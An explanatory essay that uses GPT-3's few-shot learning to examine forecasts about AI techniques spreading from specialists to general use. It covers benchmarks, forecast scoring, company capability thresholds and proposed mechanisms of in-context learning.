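# GPT-3's few-shot learning as a precedent: how AI techniques pass from specialists to general use, and how well such changes have been predicted

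## The claim, its terms and how a forecast is scored

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a 2020 paper, is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. It drew attention because a person could get it to do a new task by typing in a few examples, when the usual method was for a specialist to train a model for each task. People who forecast AI have since used it as a precedent, predicting that other techniques only specialists can use today will soon come into general use. To judge that inference, one needs to know what GPT-3 changed in practice.

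### Sorting complaints in 2019 and with a prompt

Suppose a bank wants to sort its customers' complaints by topic. It might take its topics from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public complaint database, such as managing an account, closing an account and problems with charges. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) uses 176,942 complaints from that database about checking and savings accounts alone, of which 96,156 fell under managing an account.

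In 2019 the bank would have needed someone who knew machine learning. That person would probably have started from BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. Such a model's behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) compare to knobs in *Dive into Deep Learning*. Training is the search for good values for them. The model makes predictions on some data, a formula measures how wrong they are, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. These steps are repeated many times. Google had set BERT's roughly 350 million parameters by training it to fill in words removed from books and Wikipedia articles. This gave BERT a good deal of information about English but none about the bank's list of topics.

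Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on examples of one task, supplies the missing part. Staff read a few thousand complaints and mark each with its topic, which is called its label. The specialist adds a layer to BERT that outputs a choice among the topics, then runs the training procedure on the labelled complaints, which changes BERT's own parameters as well as the new layer's. The specialist keeps some labelled complaints out of the training, because the only fair test of the model uses complaints it was not trained on. When researchers publish such a test so that everybody can measure models on the same questions, it is called a benchmark. The bank then has to keep the finished model running on a server, and if it adds a topic next year, somebody has to label complaints and train the model again.

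Labelling is the expensive part. Brown, Mann and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), wrote that each task usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Research on complaints uses numbers near the bottom of that range. *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification* (2023) used 3,449 social media posts for the easier question of whether a post is a complaint. Using fewer labels can hurt performance. In *Complaint Identification in Social Media with Transformer Networks* (2020), BERT did not perform well on other kinds of complaint after fine-tuning on one of the smaller sets, such as food or cars.

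The same job can be done with a prompt, which is the text a user gives to a model. The bank's complaints manager writes out the list of topics, pastes in a few dozen old complaints with the right topic after each, and adds a new complaint at the end. The model continues the text with a topic, and none of its parameters change. It adapts to the task from the text of the prompt alone, which Brown and colleagues call in-context learning. Prompting is few-shot with several worked examples (for GPT-3 typically 10 to 100, as many as fitted into the 2,048 word fragments it could take in at once), one-shot with a single example, and zero-shot with only an instruction. The manager still needs complaints with known topics to check how often the model is wrong, but she does not need thousands of them, and she can make a first attempt without the specialist.

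### The argument from precedent

Call any repeatable way of getting a result a technique; fine-tuning is one and few-shot prompting is another. The argument then runs:

1. GPT-3 turned a specialist's technique into one for everybody.
2. Technique X now stands where language models stood before GPT-3.
3. So X will soon be for everybody.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a version of this claim in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. They describe today's practice as a return to the situation before GPT-3, because developers fine-tune large models on narrow tasks and get abilities that break down outside them. They predict that training across thousands of varied environments will bring RL "its own GPT-3 moment". They have a commercial interest in the prediction, since the essay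 ends by inviting software engineers to join them in building such environments. This is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't refute it.

Barnett and colleagues' conclusion is also narrower than the third step above. They predict models that adapt quickly to tasks they were not trained on, but they don't predict who will be able to use them. A model could adapt well from three examples and still be available only inside one company. People can easily confuse adaptability with access in GPT-3's case because its adaptability allowed non-specialists to use it.

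The third step does not strictly follow from the other two, either. Someone may accept the history and the likeness but still doubt the "soon", because a similar starting point is little evidence of how long the next change will take. "For everybody" also needs to be clarified before anyone can agree or disagree with it.

### Four stages of availability

When people say that a technique "became mainstream" they may have any of four conditions in mind.

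| Stage | Meaning | In the complaints example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Someone has published a result | A paper reports that a model sorts text well from a few examples |
| Obtainable | Outsiders can get the technique | The bank can download the model or buy access to it |
| Usable without training | Non-specialists succeed with it | The complaints manager gets a sorting she can act on |
| In wide use | Many people rely on it | Complaints departments sort this way as a matter of routine |

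A technique can stay at one stage for a long time without reaching the next. A complaints manager who read the GPT-3 paper on the day it appeared could not have run the model. With BERT, the gap came at a later stage. Anyone could download the model for free, but the manager could not have done anything useful with it.

Evidence is easiest to misread at the stage where non-specialists are supposed to succeed. Wang, Pang and Lin (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Text Classifiers*, found zero-shot prompting effective on three of four datasets and concluded that it would especially help small businesses and teams without much knowledge of text classification. That is plausible, but the study measured how accurately models classified text in four datasets. A direct test would give the tool to office staff and count how many of them got acceptable classifications.

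Ease of use does not by itself determine what organisations do, either. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most large models, given only an instruction, matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-type model at classifying sentiment (whether a text expresses pleasure or displeasure). On topic classification, which is the bank's problem, the fine-tuned models beat most of the large ones. This is probably because topics follow a particular set of written guidelines, and a model can learn more about how to apply them from labelled examples than from general knowledge.

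Cost can also be a reason to keep using fine-tuning. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a small fine-tuned model sorted free-text survey answers and passed only those on which its confidence fell below 0.5 to GPT-3.5, a successor of GPT-3. The combination reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false assignments) of 97.5%, at 4.4% of the running cost of sending everything to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so the saving may differ at current prices. Some organisations also face limits on which models they may run. *LLM-based Models for Detecting Emerging Topics in Service Feedback* (2026) describes a project that sorted taxpayers' comments into 13 categories and tried both prompting and fine-tuning, but only on fairly small models, partly because of organisational constraints. Fine-tuning, the specialist's technique, is therefore still used alongside the easier prompting,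 sometimes in the same system.

A technique does not always pass through the stages in order. It can reach wide use through products that specialists build, without ever becoming usable by the people who depend on it. Millions of people relied on trained speech recognisers when they talked to their phones, for example, but hardly any of them could have trained one. A forecaster who predicts wide use should specify whether people will operate the technique themselves or rely on what others do with it.

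### Two senses of "capability threshold"

Forecasts of this sort often depend on the idea that a technique crosses a capability threshold, which here means the level of performance at which it starts to work for people without specialist skill. For the complaints manager, that might be when a plainly worded prompt gives the right topic often enough that correcting the mistakes takes less time than sorting by hand.

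AI companies use the phrase "capability threshold" differently. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities, it describes what a model could do, or help someone do, that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches a "High" threshold, and during development if it reaches a "Critical" one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, for cybersecurity. The wording of such thresholds is changing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the industry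 tie shared thresholds largely to perplexity, a general measure of how well a model predicts text, and let developers go past each one only after showing that their safeguards suffice.

The two senses can conflict. The Critical cybersecurity threshold concerns attacks that a model can carry out without human help, so crossing it may be no evidence of what beginners can do with the model. Crossing it also requires the company to add safeguards, which may keep the ability out of the public's reach.

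They overlap when a framework measures danger by how much a model helps beginners. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". An earlier version of Anthropic's policy similarly referred to people with basic technical backgrounds, and gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. Anthropic's May 2026 revision changed a different threshold, the one for novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists significantly lower barriers to entry for attackers among the cyber risks it covers.

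*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, points out that the novice threshold leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The same problem arises with harmless tasks. If one office worker in ten can get a prompt to sort complaints properly, it is unclear whether prompting has become usable without training. Researchers can measure the share who succeed in trials with beginners, but somebody still has to decide how large that share must be. The framework's novices are also not "everybody", since a person with a science degree has already had a fair amount of training.

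### Scoring a forecast

Grading a forecast requires resolution criteria, which are conditions, stated in advance, that decide whether it came true. "Prompting will soon be for everybody" has no such criteria. A gradable version might read: "By 31 December 2027, at least 50 out of 100 office workers with no programming experience, given an hour and a tool on public sale, will sort 500 complaints by topic and agree with an expert on 450 of them." Each of those numbers is debatable, but this version specifies a stage (usable without training) and a date, and two people who disagree about AI could agree on whether it came true.

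*A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* shows how hard it is to grade a forecast that doesn't specify what would count as correct. Its author guessed, more than a year before the GPT-3 paper, that the model's training data would be 400 gigabytes of text plus pictures, and later graded the guess "True for text, false for pictures", citing a figure of 570 gigabytes of filtered text. The author considered 400 close enough to 570, but a stricter judge might not, and the guess as quoted includes no margin of error that could settle it. The guess also had two parts, so it could be graded true, false or half true depending on the judge.

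Most careful forecasters state a probability instead of a plain yes or no, and the usual way to grade it is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives the office-worker prediction an 80% chance. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the prediction comes true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times as much, if it does not. Someone who answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

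When the error is squared and the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score for stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating confidence can never improve the expected score. Because of the second term, even a person who says 80% about things that happen four times in five will average 0.16, and will score 0.64 on about one question in five. One missed forecast is therefore very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and one hit is even weaker evidence.

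A common starting point for a probability such as the 80% is a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the predicted event happened. The set of past cases that seem comparable to the present one is called the reference class. Suppose a reference class contains ten techniques that once required a specialist, and three of them became usable without training within two years. (A prediction about a period of roughly that length is a short-window forecast.) The base rate is 30%. A forecaster who had said 30% for each of the ten would have an average score of 0.21. One who had said 80% each time, perhaps with GPT-3 in mind, would have averaged 0.46, which is much worse than the score for answering 50% throughout.

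The base rate is easy to calculate once the reference class is chosen, but people disagree about which class to choose. The ten cases could be techniques for handling text, machine learning techniques of any kind, or office software in general, and each choice may give a different rate. In its simplest form, the argument from precedent uses a class with one member, chosen because the event happened there, so the base rate is bound to be 100%. One very close parallel is sometimes better evidence than many loose ones, but the argument then depends almost entirely on whether X really is where language models were before GPT-3.

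## What GPT-3's few-shot learning was and why it worked

### The same technique in 2019

Forecasters who compare a technique to language models before GPT-3 can use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as a concrete reference point. Its researchers had already tried putting worked examples in the prompt. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, and put a few sample questions and answers before each one to show the model the short answer style. GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly. Their smallest model scored no higher than 1.0%, the score of a trivial program that gives the most common answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "where". Systems that searched documents for the answer scored between 30% and 50%. Given pairs of English and French sentences as examples, GPT-2 translated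 into French slightly worse than a program that replaces each word using a bilingual word list. Radford and colleagues wrote that, for practical purposes, the model's performance without fine-tuning was "still far from use-able".

Few-shot prompting was therefore a year old when GPT-3 appeared. Researchers had demonstrated it, but it worked too poorly to be useful. Brown and colleagues tested whether it would work in a much larger model. Text prediction had improved smoothly as models grew, and a model that adapts from its prompt has to hold many skills in its parameters, so they thought the ability to adapt might also grow with size.

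### The experiment

OpenAI trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest, the one people mean by GPT-3, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Each model had nearly the same design as GPT-2 and trained on 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that software splits text into. Most of the text came from a filtered copy of the web, with books and Wikipedia added, and 93% of the words were English. The only training task was to predict the next token.

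The researchers then tested the models zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot on more than two dozen benchmarks, drawing the examples at random from each benchmark's training questions. Where a benchmark had a spare set of labelled questions, they tried several numbers of examples on that set and used the best number for the real test.

A prompt from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, is short enough to print whole:

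```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

GPT-3 handles it as follows.

1. Software cuts the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. The lists pass through 96 layers. Each layer has 96 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A further component, the MLP block, then processes each token's numbers separately.
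3. At the final colon, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one.
4. The researcher's program compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" and takes the higher as the answer.

For each new review, the program sends the two examples again, followed by the new review, because the model keeps nothing from the previous run. A user can change the task by changing the text, so one copy of GPT-3 could handle every task in the paper, whereas fine-tuning produces a separate set of parameters for each task.

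### Results

The most often quoted result is for SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, the larger version of the model that the bank's specialist would have used in 2019, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. A general model given a few pages of examples had roughly matched an ordinary fine-tuned model from 2018, but it was still far behind the best fine-tuned system of its own time, which scored 89.0. On the development questions, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT-Large.

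Other benchmarks show more clearly how much the examples contributed. The figures below give the percentage of answers GPT-3 got right, alongside the best earlier results that Brown and colleagues list.

| Benchmark | Task | No examples | One | Several | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
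| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Winogrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| RACE (high school) | Answer multiple-choice reading questions | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Stray characters | Remove punctuation inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | none |

TriviaQA was GPT-3's most impressive win. The earlier system with 68.0% had been fine-tuned for the task and could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 could use only what was stored in its parameters. But GPT-3 had already learned the facts in training. It scored 64.3% with no examples, and the examples added seven points. On Natural Questions, the examples doubled GPT-3's score to about seven times GPT-2's, though fine-tuned systems still scored higher.

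The examples for LAMBADA served a different purpose, which was to show that the answer must be the single word that ends the passage. Without them, a language model may produce a sensible continuation that is too long. Several example passages, each with a blank at the end and a one-word answer, make the rule clear. One example was not enough, and GPT-3 scored lower with it than with none.

The researchers made up the task of removing stray characters (turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession"), so the training text probably contained little like it. The model solved almost none of the cases from the instruction alone, but solved two thirds with 100 examples. This is the paper's best evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar procedure from a prompt. Brown and colleagues also tested arithmetic, and the largest model did far better than the others.

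"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also tested whether people could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones. About 80 people tried and were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 86% for articles from a deliberately bad model.

### Failures and contaminated tests

GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%, on WiC, a SuperGLUE task in which the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers tried several phrasings of the task, and none worked well. On ANLI, where the model must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the seven smaller models scored at chance, but in the third round GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system. On RACE, a set of school reading exams, giving GPT-3 examples hardly helped, and it got about half as many questions right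 as the best fine-tuned system.

Several of these tasks require comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 might be bad at this because it reads only from left to right, while models such as BERT use the words on both sides. But later that year, Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, used 32 WiC examples to fine-tune a model that reads in both directions, and it also stayed at chance. BERT-Large reached 69.6% on WiC with the full training set. For this task, the shortage of examples may have mattered at least as much as the direction of reading.

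GPT-3 may also have seen some of the answers during training, because its training text came from the web, where many benchmarks can be found. OpenAI tried to remove the overlaps beforehand, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead flagged every test question that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text and rescored the model on the rest. They flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. The exceptions included the original Winograd puzzles about pronouns, 132 of which were in the training text, and PIQA, a test of everyday physics, where the score fell by three points. Brown and colleagues marked both results with an asterisk and dropped several Wikipedia-based tests altogether.

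This check is reassuring about most of the results, but the researchers noted that the unflagged questions might happen to be easier, which would hide the effect of memorising the flagged ones. They considered this unlikely because so many benchmarks showed a change near zero, and because small models, which can memorise less, showed a similar pattern.

The paper also reports that GPT-3 repeated and contradicted itself in long passages and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. It was "expensive and inconvenient" to run, which mattered to anyone hoping to use it outside a large company.

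### Early objections

Schick and Schütze questioned whether few-shot performance required a model as large as GPT-3. Their model had 223 million parameters, about a thousandth as many. They rewrote each task as a sentence with a gap. A restaurant review, for instance, is followed by "It was ___", and the model is fine-tuned to prefer "great" for good reviews and "terrible" for bad ones. They trained several models with different wordings, had them label up to 20,000 unlabelled texts, and trained a final model on those labels. With 32 labelled examples per task, the final model scored 74.0 on SuperGLUE, compared with GPT-3's 71.8. A version that repeats the labelling in several rounds scored 75.4.

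The objection is right about labels, since a small model could also manage with very few. But Schick and Schütze's method still required somebody to write the gap sentences, run the fine-tuning on a graphics processor for several hours and keep a separate model for each task. The complaints manager could not have done this. Before GPT-3 she lacked both labelled data and expertise, and their method solved only the first problem. A forecaster who hears that a technique now needs much less data should ask whether it also needs less skill.

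In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that earlier few-shot work had relied on more than a few labelled examples. Brown and colleagues had used spare labelled questions to try different phrasings and numbers of examples. If a researcher uses hundreds of labelled questions to find a good prompt containing 32 examples, the method has used hundreds of labels. Perez and colleagues therefore tested how well someone could choose a prompt using only the few examples available to put in it. They tested nine models, including GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question (such as where somebody was born), with five examples and an average of 12 phrasings for each kind. To choose a phrasing, they hid each of the five examples in turn and checked how well the model predicted it from the other four.

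The phrasings they chose in this way were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones. With the largest GPT-3, they found the best phrasing 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. In about 27% of cases, their choice lowered accuracy by around 13% compared with an average phrasing. They concluded that earlier work had "significantly overestimated" few-shot ability.

Their evidence is a good reason to lower the published figures, but most of the effect remains after a loss of 5 to 7 points. That loss is also for a user who won't label any more examples, which is a stricter condition than in most practical situations. The complaints manager already needs some labelled complaints to measure errors, and she could label another batch to choose between prompts.

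Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy can depend heavily on the order of the examples in a prompt, a problem that is worse for beginners. They gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems. The swings persisted with 16 examples and could remain large in bigger models. This is hard to reconcile with a footnote in Schick and Schütze's paper, which reports, from correspondence with the GPT-3 researchers, that the exact choice of examples had little impact. Perhaps the effect shrinks when a score averages over many questions with different examples, as most of the SuperGLUE results did.

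Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to three biases. The model favours labels frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. When the prompt gave three positive examples followed by one negative, the model classified nearly 90% of reviews as negative. In a test with 14 topics, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

Their remedy was to measure the bias and divide it out. In the prompt printed above, they replaced the last review with "N/A", which should make the two labels equally likely. The model gave "Positive" 61.8%. For a real review, the corrected score of each label is

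corrected score = *p*(label | review) / *p*(label | "N/A")

Suppose the model assigns "Positive" a probability of 60% for a lukewarm review. The corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and reduced the swings.

Correcting the bias takes a few lines of code and no extra labels, but it requires someone who knows that the bias exists and can read the model's probabilities. Zhao and colleagues say that one advantage of prompting is that people without technical expertise can use it. Anybody could indeed write a prompt, but their results imply that writing one that worked reliably still took some expertise in 2021. Researchers have kept working on the problem. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025)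 lists recent methods for choosing examples, ordering them and wording the template, and it treats the choice of examples as the most important.

### Do the examples teach the task?

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. They thought it depended on the task. The ability to translate must come from training, since nobody can learn French from a page of sentence pairs, but the model might learn to unscramble words from the prompt. The answer affects the precedent because, if examples mainly select an ability the model already has, few-shot prompting will work only in fields the training data cover. A developer who wants the same effect in another field will first have to find data for it.

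An experiment with wrong labels supports the idea of selection. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones. In the film prompt, this might label "Beautiful film" as "Negative". Performance barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks for 12 models, including GPT-3. It did matter that the examples showed which labels were possible, what sort of text to expect and how the sequence was laid out.

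If correct labels hardly matter, the model cannot be learning what counts as a positive review from these examples; it already learned that in training. But Min and colleagues tested mostly familiar kinds of task, all with the possible answers fixed in advance. Their finding does not easily extend to the stray-character task, where the model has to build the answer from the input and scored only 8% with the instruction alone. GPT-3 probably does some of both, as Brown and colleagues suspected, but relies mostly on selection for ordinary tasks.

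### Induction heads

A model can adapt while its parameters stay fixed, and the best-understood part of how it does so is a small mechanism for completing repetitions. If a news story has mentioned Michael Jordan, the next "Michael" in it is probably followed by "Jordan" rather than "Jackson". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this example to explain that the mechanism doesn't depend on a stored link between the two names, so it works for any pair.

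Take the sequence A B C A B, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does. The natural continuation is C. Two attention heads in different layers produce it:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The C now carries a trace showing that B came before it.
2. At the final B, a head in a later layer searches the text for a token with the trace "B came before". It finds the C.
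3. The later head, called an induction head, passes on what it found, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

Something similar may happen in the film prompt. At the last "Sentiment:", an induction head can look up what followed the earlier ones and find "Negative" and "Positive". This would explain how a model gets the possible labels and the layout from the examples even when the labels are wrong, and perhaps also why it favours labels that appear often. It would not explain how the model picks "Positive" for "Amazing", which depends on the word's meaning.

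Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads are important for in-context learning generally. They measured in-context learning differently from Brown and colleagues. Their score is the model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text minus its average error at the 50th, so a more negative score means the model gains more from the text in between. In small models, induction heads form abruptly during training, at about the time this score improves sharply. Predicting better late in a long text is related to doing a task from examples, but a model could be good at one without being very good at the other.

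*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested the idea by setting the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. The induction heads in these models were clearly needed for the task, though the largest model seems to have had another way of doing part of it.

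*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight of the small models it studied. In the smallest, with 70 million parameters, removing the best head lowered a score for copying from the context by 1.41, but removing the MLP block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Models with stronger induction heads also tended to gain more from context, but with only eight models the correlation could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.139). So induction heads contribute to copying, but other components may matter just as much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models. Nobody has traced GPT-3's few-shot answers through all 9,216 of its attention heads.

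In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how the heads arise in a simplified version of the transformer, GPT-3's type of network, using a minimal version of the task. They proved that training moves the parameters within a space of only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of the head. The training time until the head appears grows with the square of the context's length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the time. Whether this holds for a full language model is unknown.

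### Inferring which task is meant

Another account describes what the model computes and leaves open which components do it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. A page of film reviews usually goes on being a page of film reviews. To predict its later words, a model has to work out from the earlier ones what kind of document it is reading. A few-shot prompt looks to the model like one more document, and it works out what the examples have in common. In symbols, with a sum over all the tasks that the text might represent:

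*P*(next word | prompt) = Σ *P*(next word | task, prompt) × *P*(task | prompt)

The last factor is where the examples do their work. Suppose that before reading any examples the model gives a 10% chance to "this is a list of labelled reviews" and 90% to everything else. Suppose also that each example has a probability of 0.5 if the text is such a list and 0.05 if it is not. After two examples, the weights are 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 and 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.00225, which makes labelled reviews about 92% likely. A third example brings it to 99%. (The numbers are invented, but they show why a handful of examples can be enough to identify a task, when learning the task from scratch would take thousands.)

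Xie and colleagues built an artificial language with this kind of coherence and trained small models on it. The models showed in-context learning and several oddities of real models, including sensitivity to the order of the examples and cases where a prompt without examples worked better than one with a few. Larger models were better at in-context learning than smaller ones, even when they predicted the training text equally well.

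The Bayesian account fits Min and colleagues' finding, because a list with wrong labels is still recognisably a list of labelled reviews. Later researchers extended the account, and *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers came close to the ideal Bayesian predictor even for kinds of function they had not met in training. Other evidence counts against a strict version. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that researchers have found that large language models violate the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, this property requires that a learner's predictions have no expected drift as it adds its own predicted data to what it has seen. A strict Bayesian learner that treated the order of the examples as irrelevant would also give the same answer for every order, which Zhao and colleagues' models did not. The evidence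 supports only the weaker claim that the models are roughly Bayesian about which task is meant.

### Something like gradient descent

Gradient descent is the usual algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Some researchers have proposed that a transformer does something equivalent while it reads a prompt, but adjusts temporary numbers instead of its parameters.

The idea is easiest to see with a one-number model that predicts *y* as *w* × *x*. Let *w* start at zero. With the usual squared error, one step of gradient descent on the examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂) and so on gives

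*w* = *η* Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *η* is the step size. The prediction for a new input *x* is therefore *η* Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*x*). An attention head in its simplest form does the same sum. It compares the new input with each earlier one (*x*ᵢ*x*), weights what it finds there (*y*ᵢ) by the result, and adds everything up. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new input of 3, both routes give 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, the right answer if *y* is always twice *x*. The head has made the prediction that a trained model would make, and no parameter has changed.

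Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, showed that a transformer can carry out standard learning methods, such as gradient descent, on linear problems. When they trained transformers on these problems, the transformers' predictions closely matched the ones these methods produce. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, studied language models and reported that prompting with examples and fine-tuning on them have similar effects inside the model.

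Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) dispute that last step in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They note that much of the evidence for it comes from models trained specifically to learn from examples, while GPT-3 was trained only to predict text. In a model trained on ordinary text, they found that prompting and gradient descent differed in how they changed the outputs and in how they responded to the order of the examples. The equation above is correct for a simplified form of attention and inputs that are already numbers. It proves that a transformer could learn this way, but the evidence that language models do is weak.

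These accounts are compatible. A model could use induction heads, among other parts, to infer the task, and on numerical problems the same parts might carry out something like a training step.

### Training data that produce the ability

OpenAI did not train GPT-3 to learn from examples, so something in ordinary text must have led to it. Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause by varying the training data. Three properties encouraged in-context learning:

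- Items come in bursts. A surname may appear ten times in one article and then not again for months.
- There are very many rare items, like the long tail of seldom-used words and names in a language.
- Meanings shift with the context, as "bank" does between a story about money and one about a river.

Such data would have this effect because a model can store in its parameters the meaning of a common word with a fixed use, but it will predict a rare name that fills one article better by using the article itself. In Chan and colleagues' first experiments, models that got better at using context got worse at storing facts in their parameters.

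They found the ability in transformers but not in recurrent networks trained on the same data. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text step by step and keeps a running summary. Xie and colleagues did find in-context learning in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, trained on their artificial language. Both results can be correct because the two studies used different data and tasks, but the ability is not unique to transformers.

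Chan and colleagues note that natural data in many domains besides language also have bursts and long tails, which gives some support to people who expect in-context learning to appear in fields such as robotics. The support is limited, because data can have the right statistical pattern without there being enough of it. GPT-2 also trained on natural text, but only 40 gigabytes, and it answered 4.1% of the questions correctly. Anyone who predicts a similar advance for another technique should therefore be able to name the data that would serve as the web did for GPT-3, and say roughly how much of it exists.

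## Whether GPT-3 crossed a threshold

The argument from precedent is stronger if few-shot prompting began to work abruptly at some model size, because another technique might then do the same, and a forecaster who judged it by its poor current results would miss the change. If few-shot performance instead improved steadily up to GPT-3, smaller models' scores were a fair guide to what was coming, and technique X's current scores may be too.

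### Arithmetic at eight sizes of model

The best evidence for an abrupt change comes from arithmetic. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems of each of ten kinds, put 50 solved examples in the prompt, and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. The full GPT-3 solved 100% of two-digit additions, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. It solved about a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time.

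GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers to the three-digit arithmetic problems. The researchers searched the training text for these problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall.

On most of its benchmarks, however, the paper reports "relatively smooth scaling" with model size. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, is typical. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with several examples in the prompt.

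| Parameters | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 100.0 |

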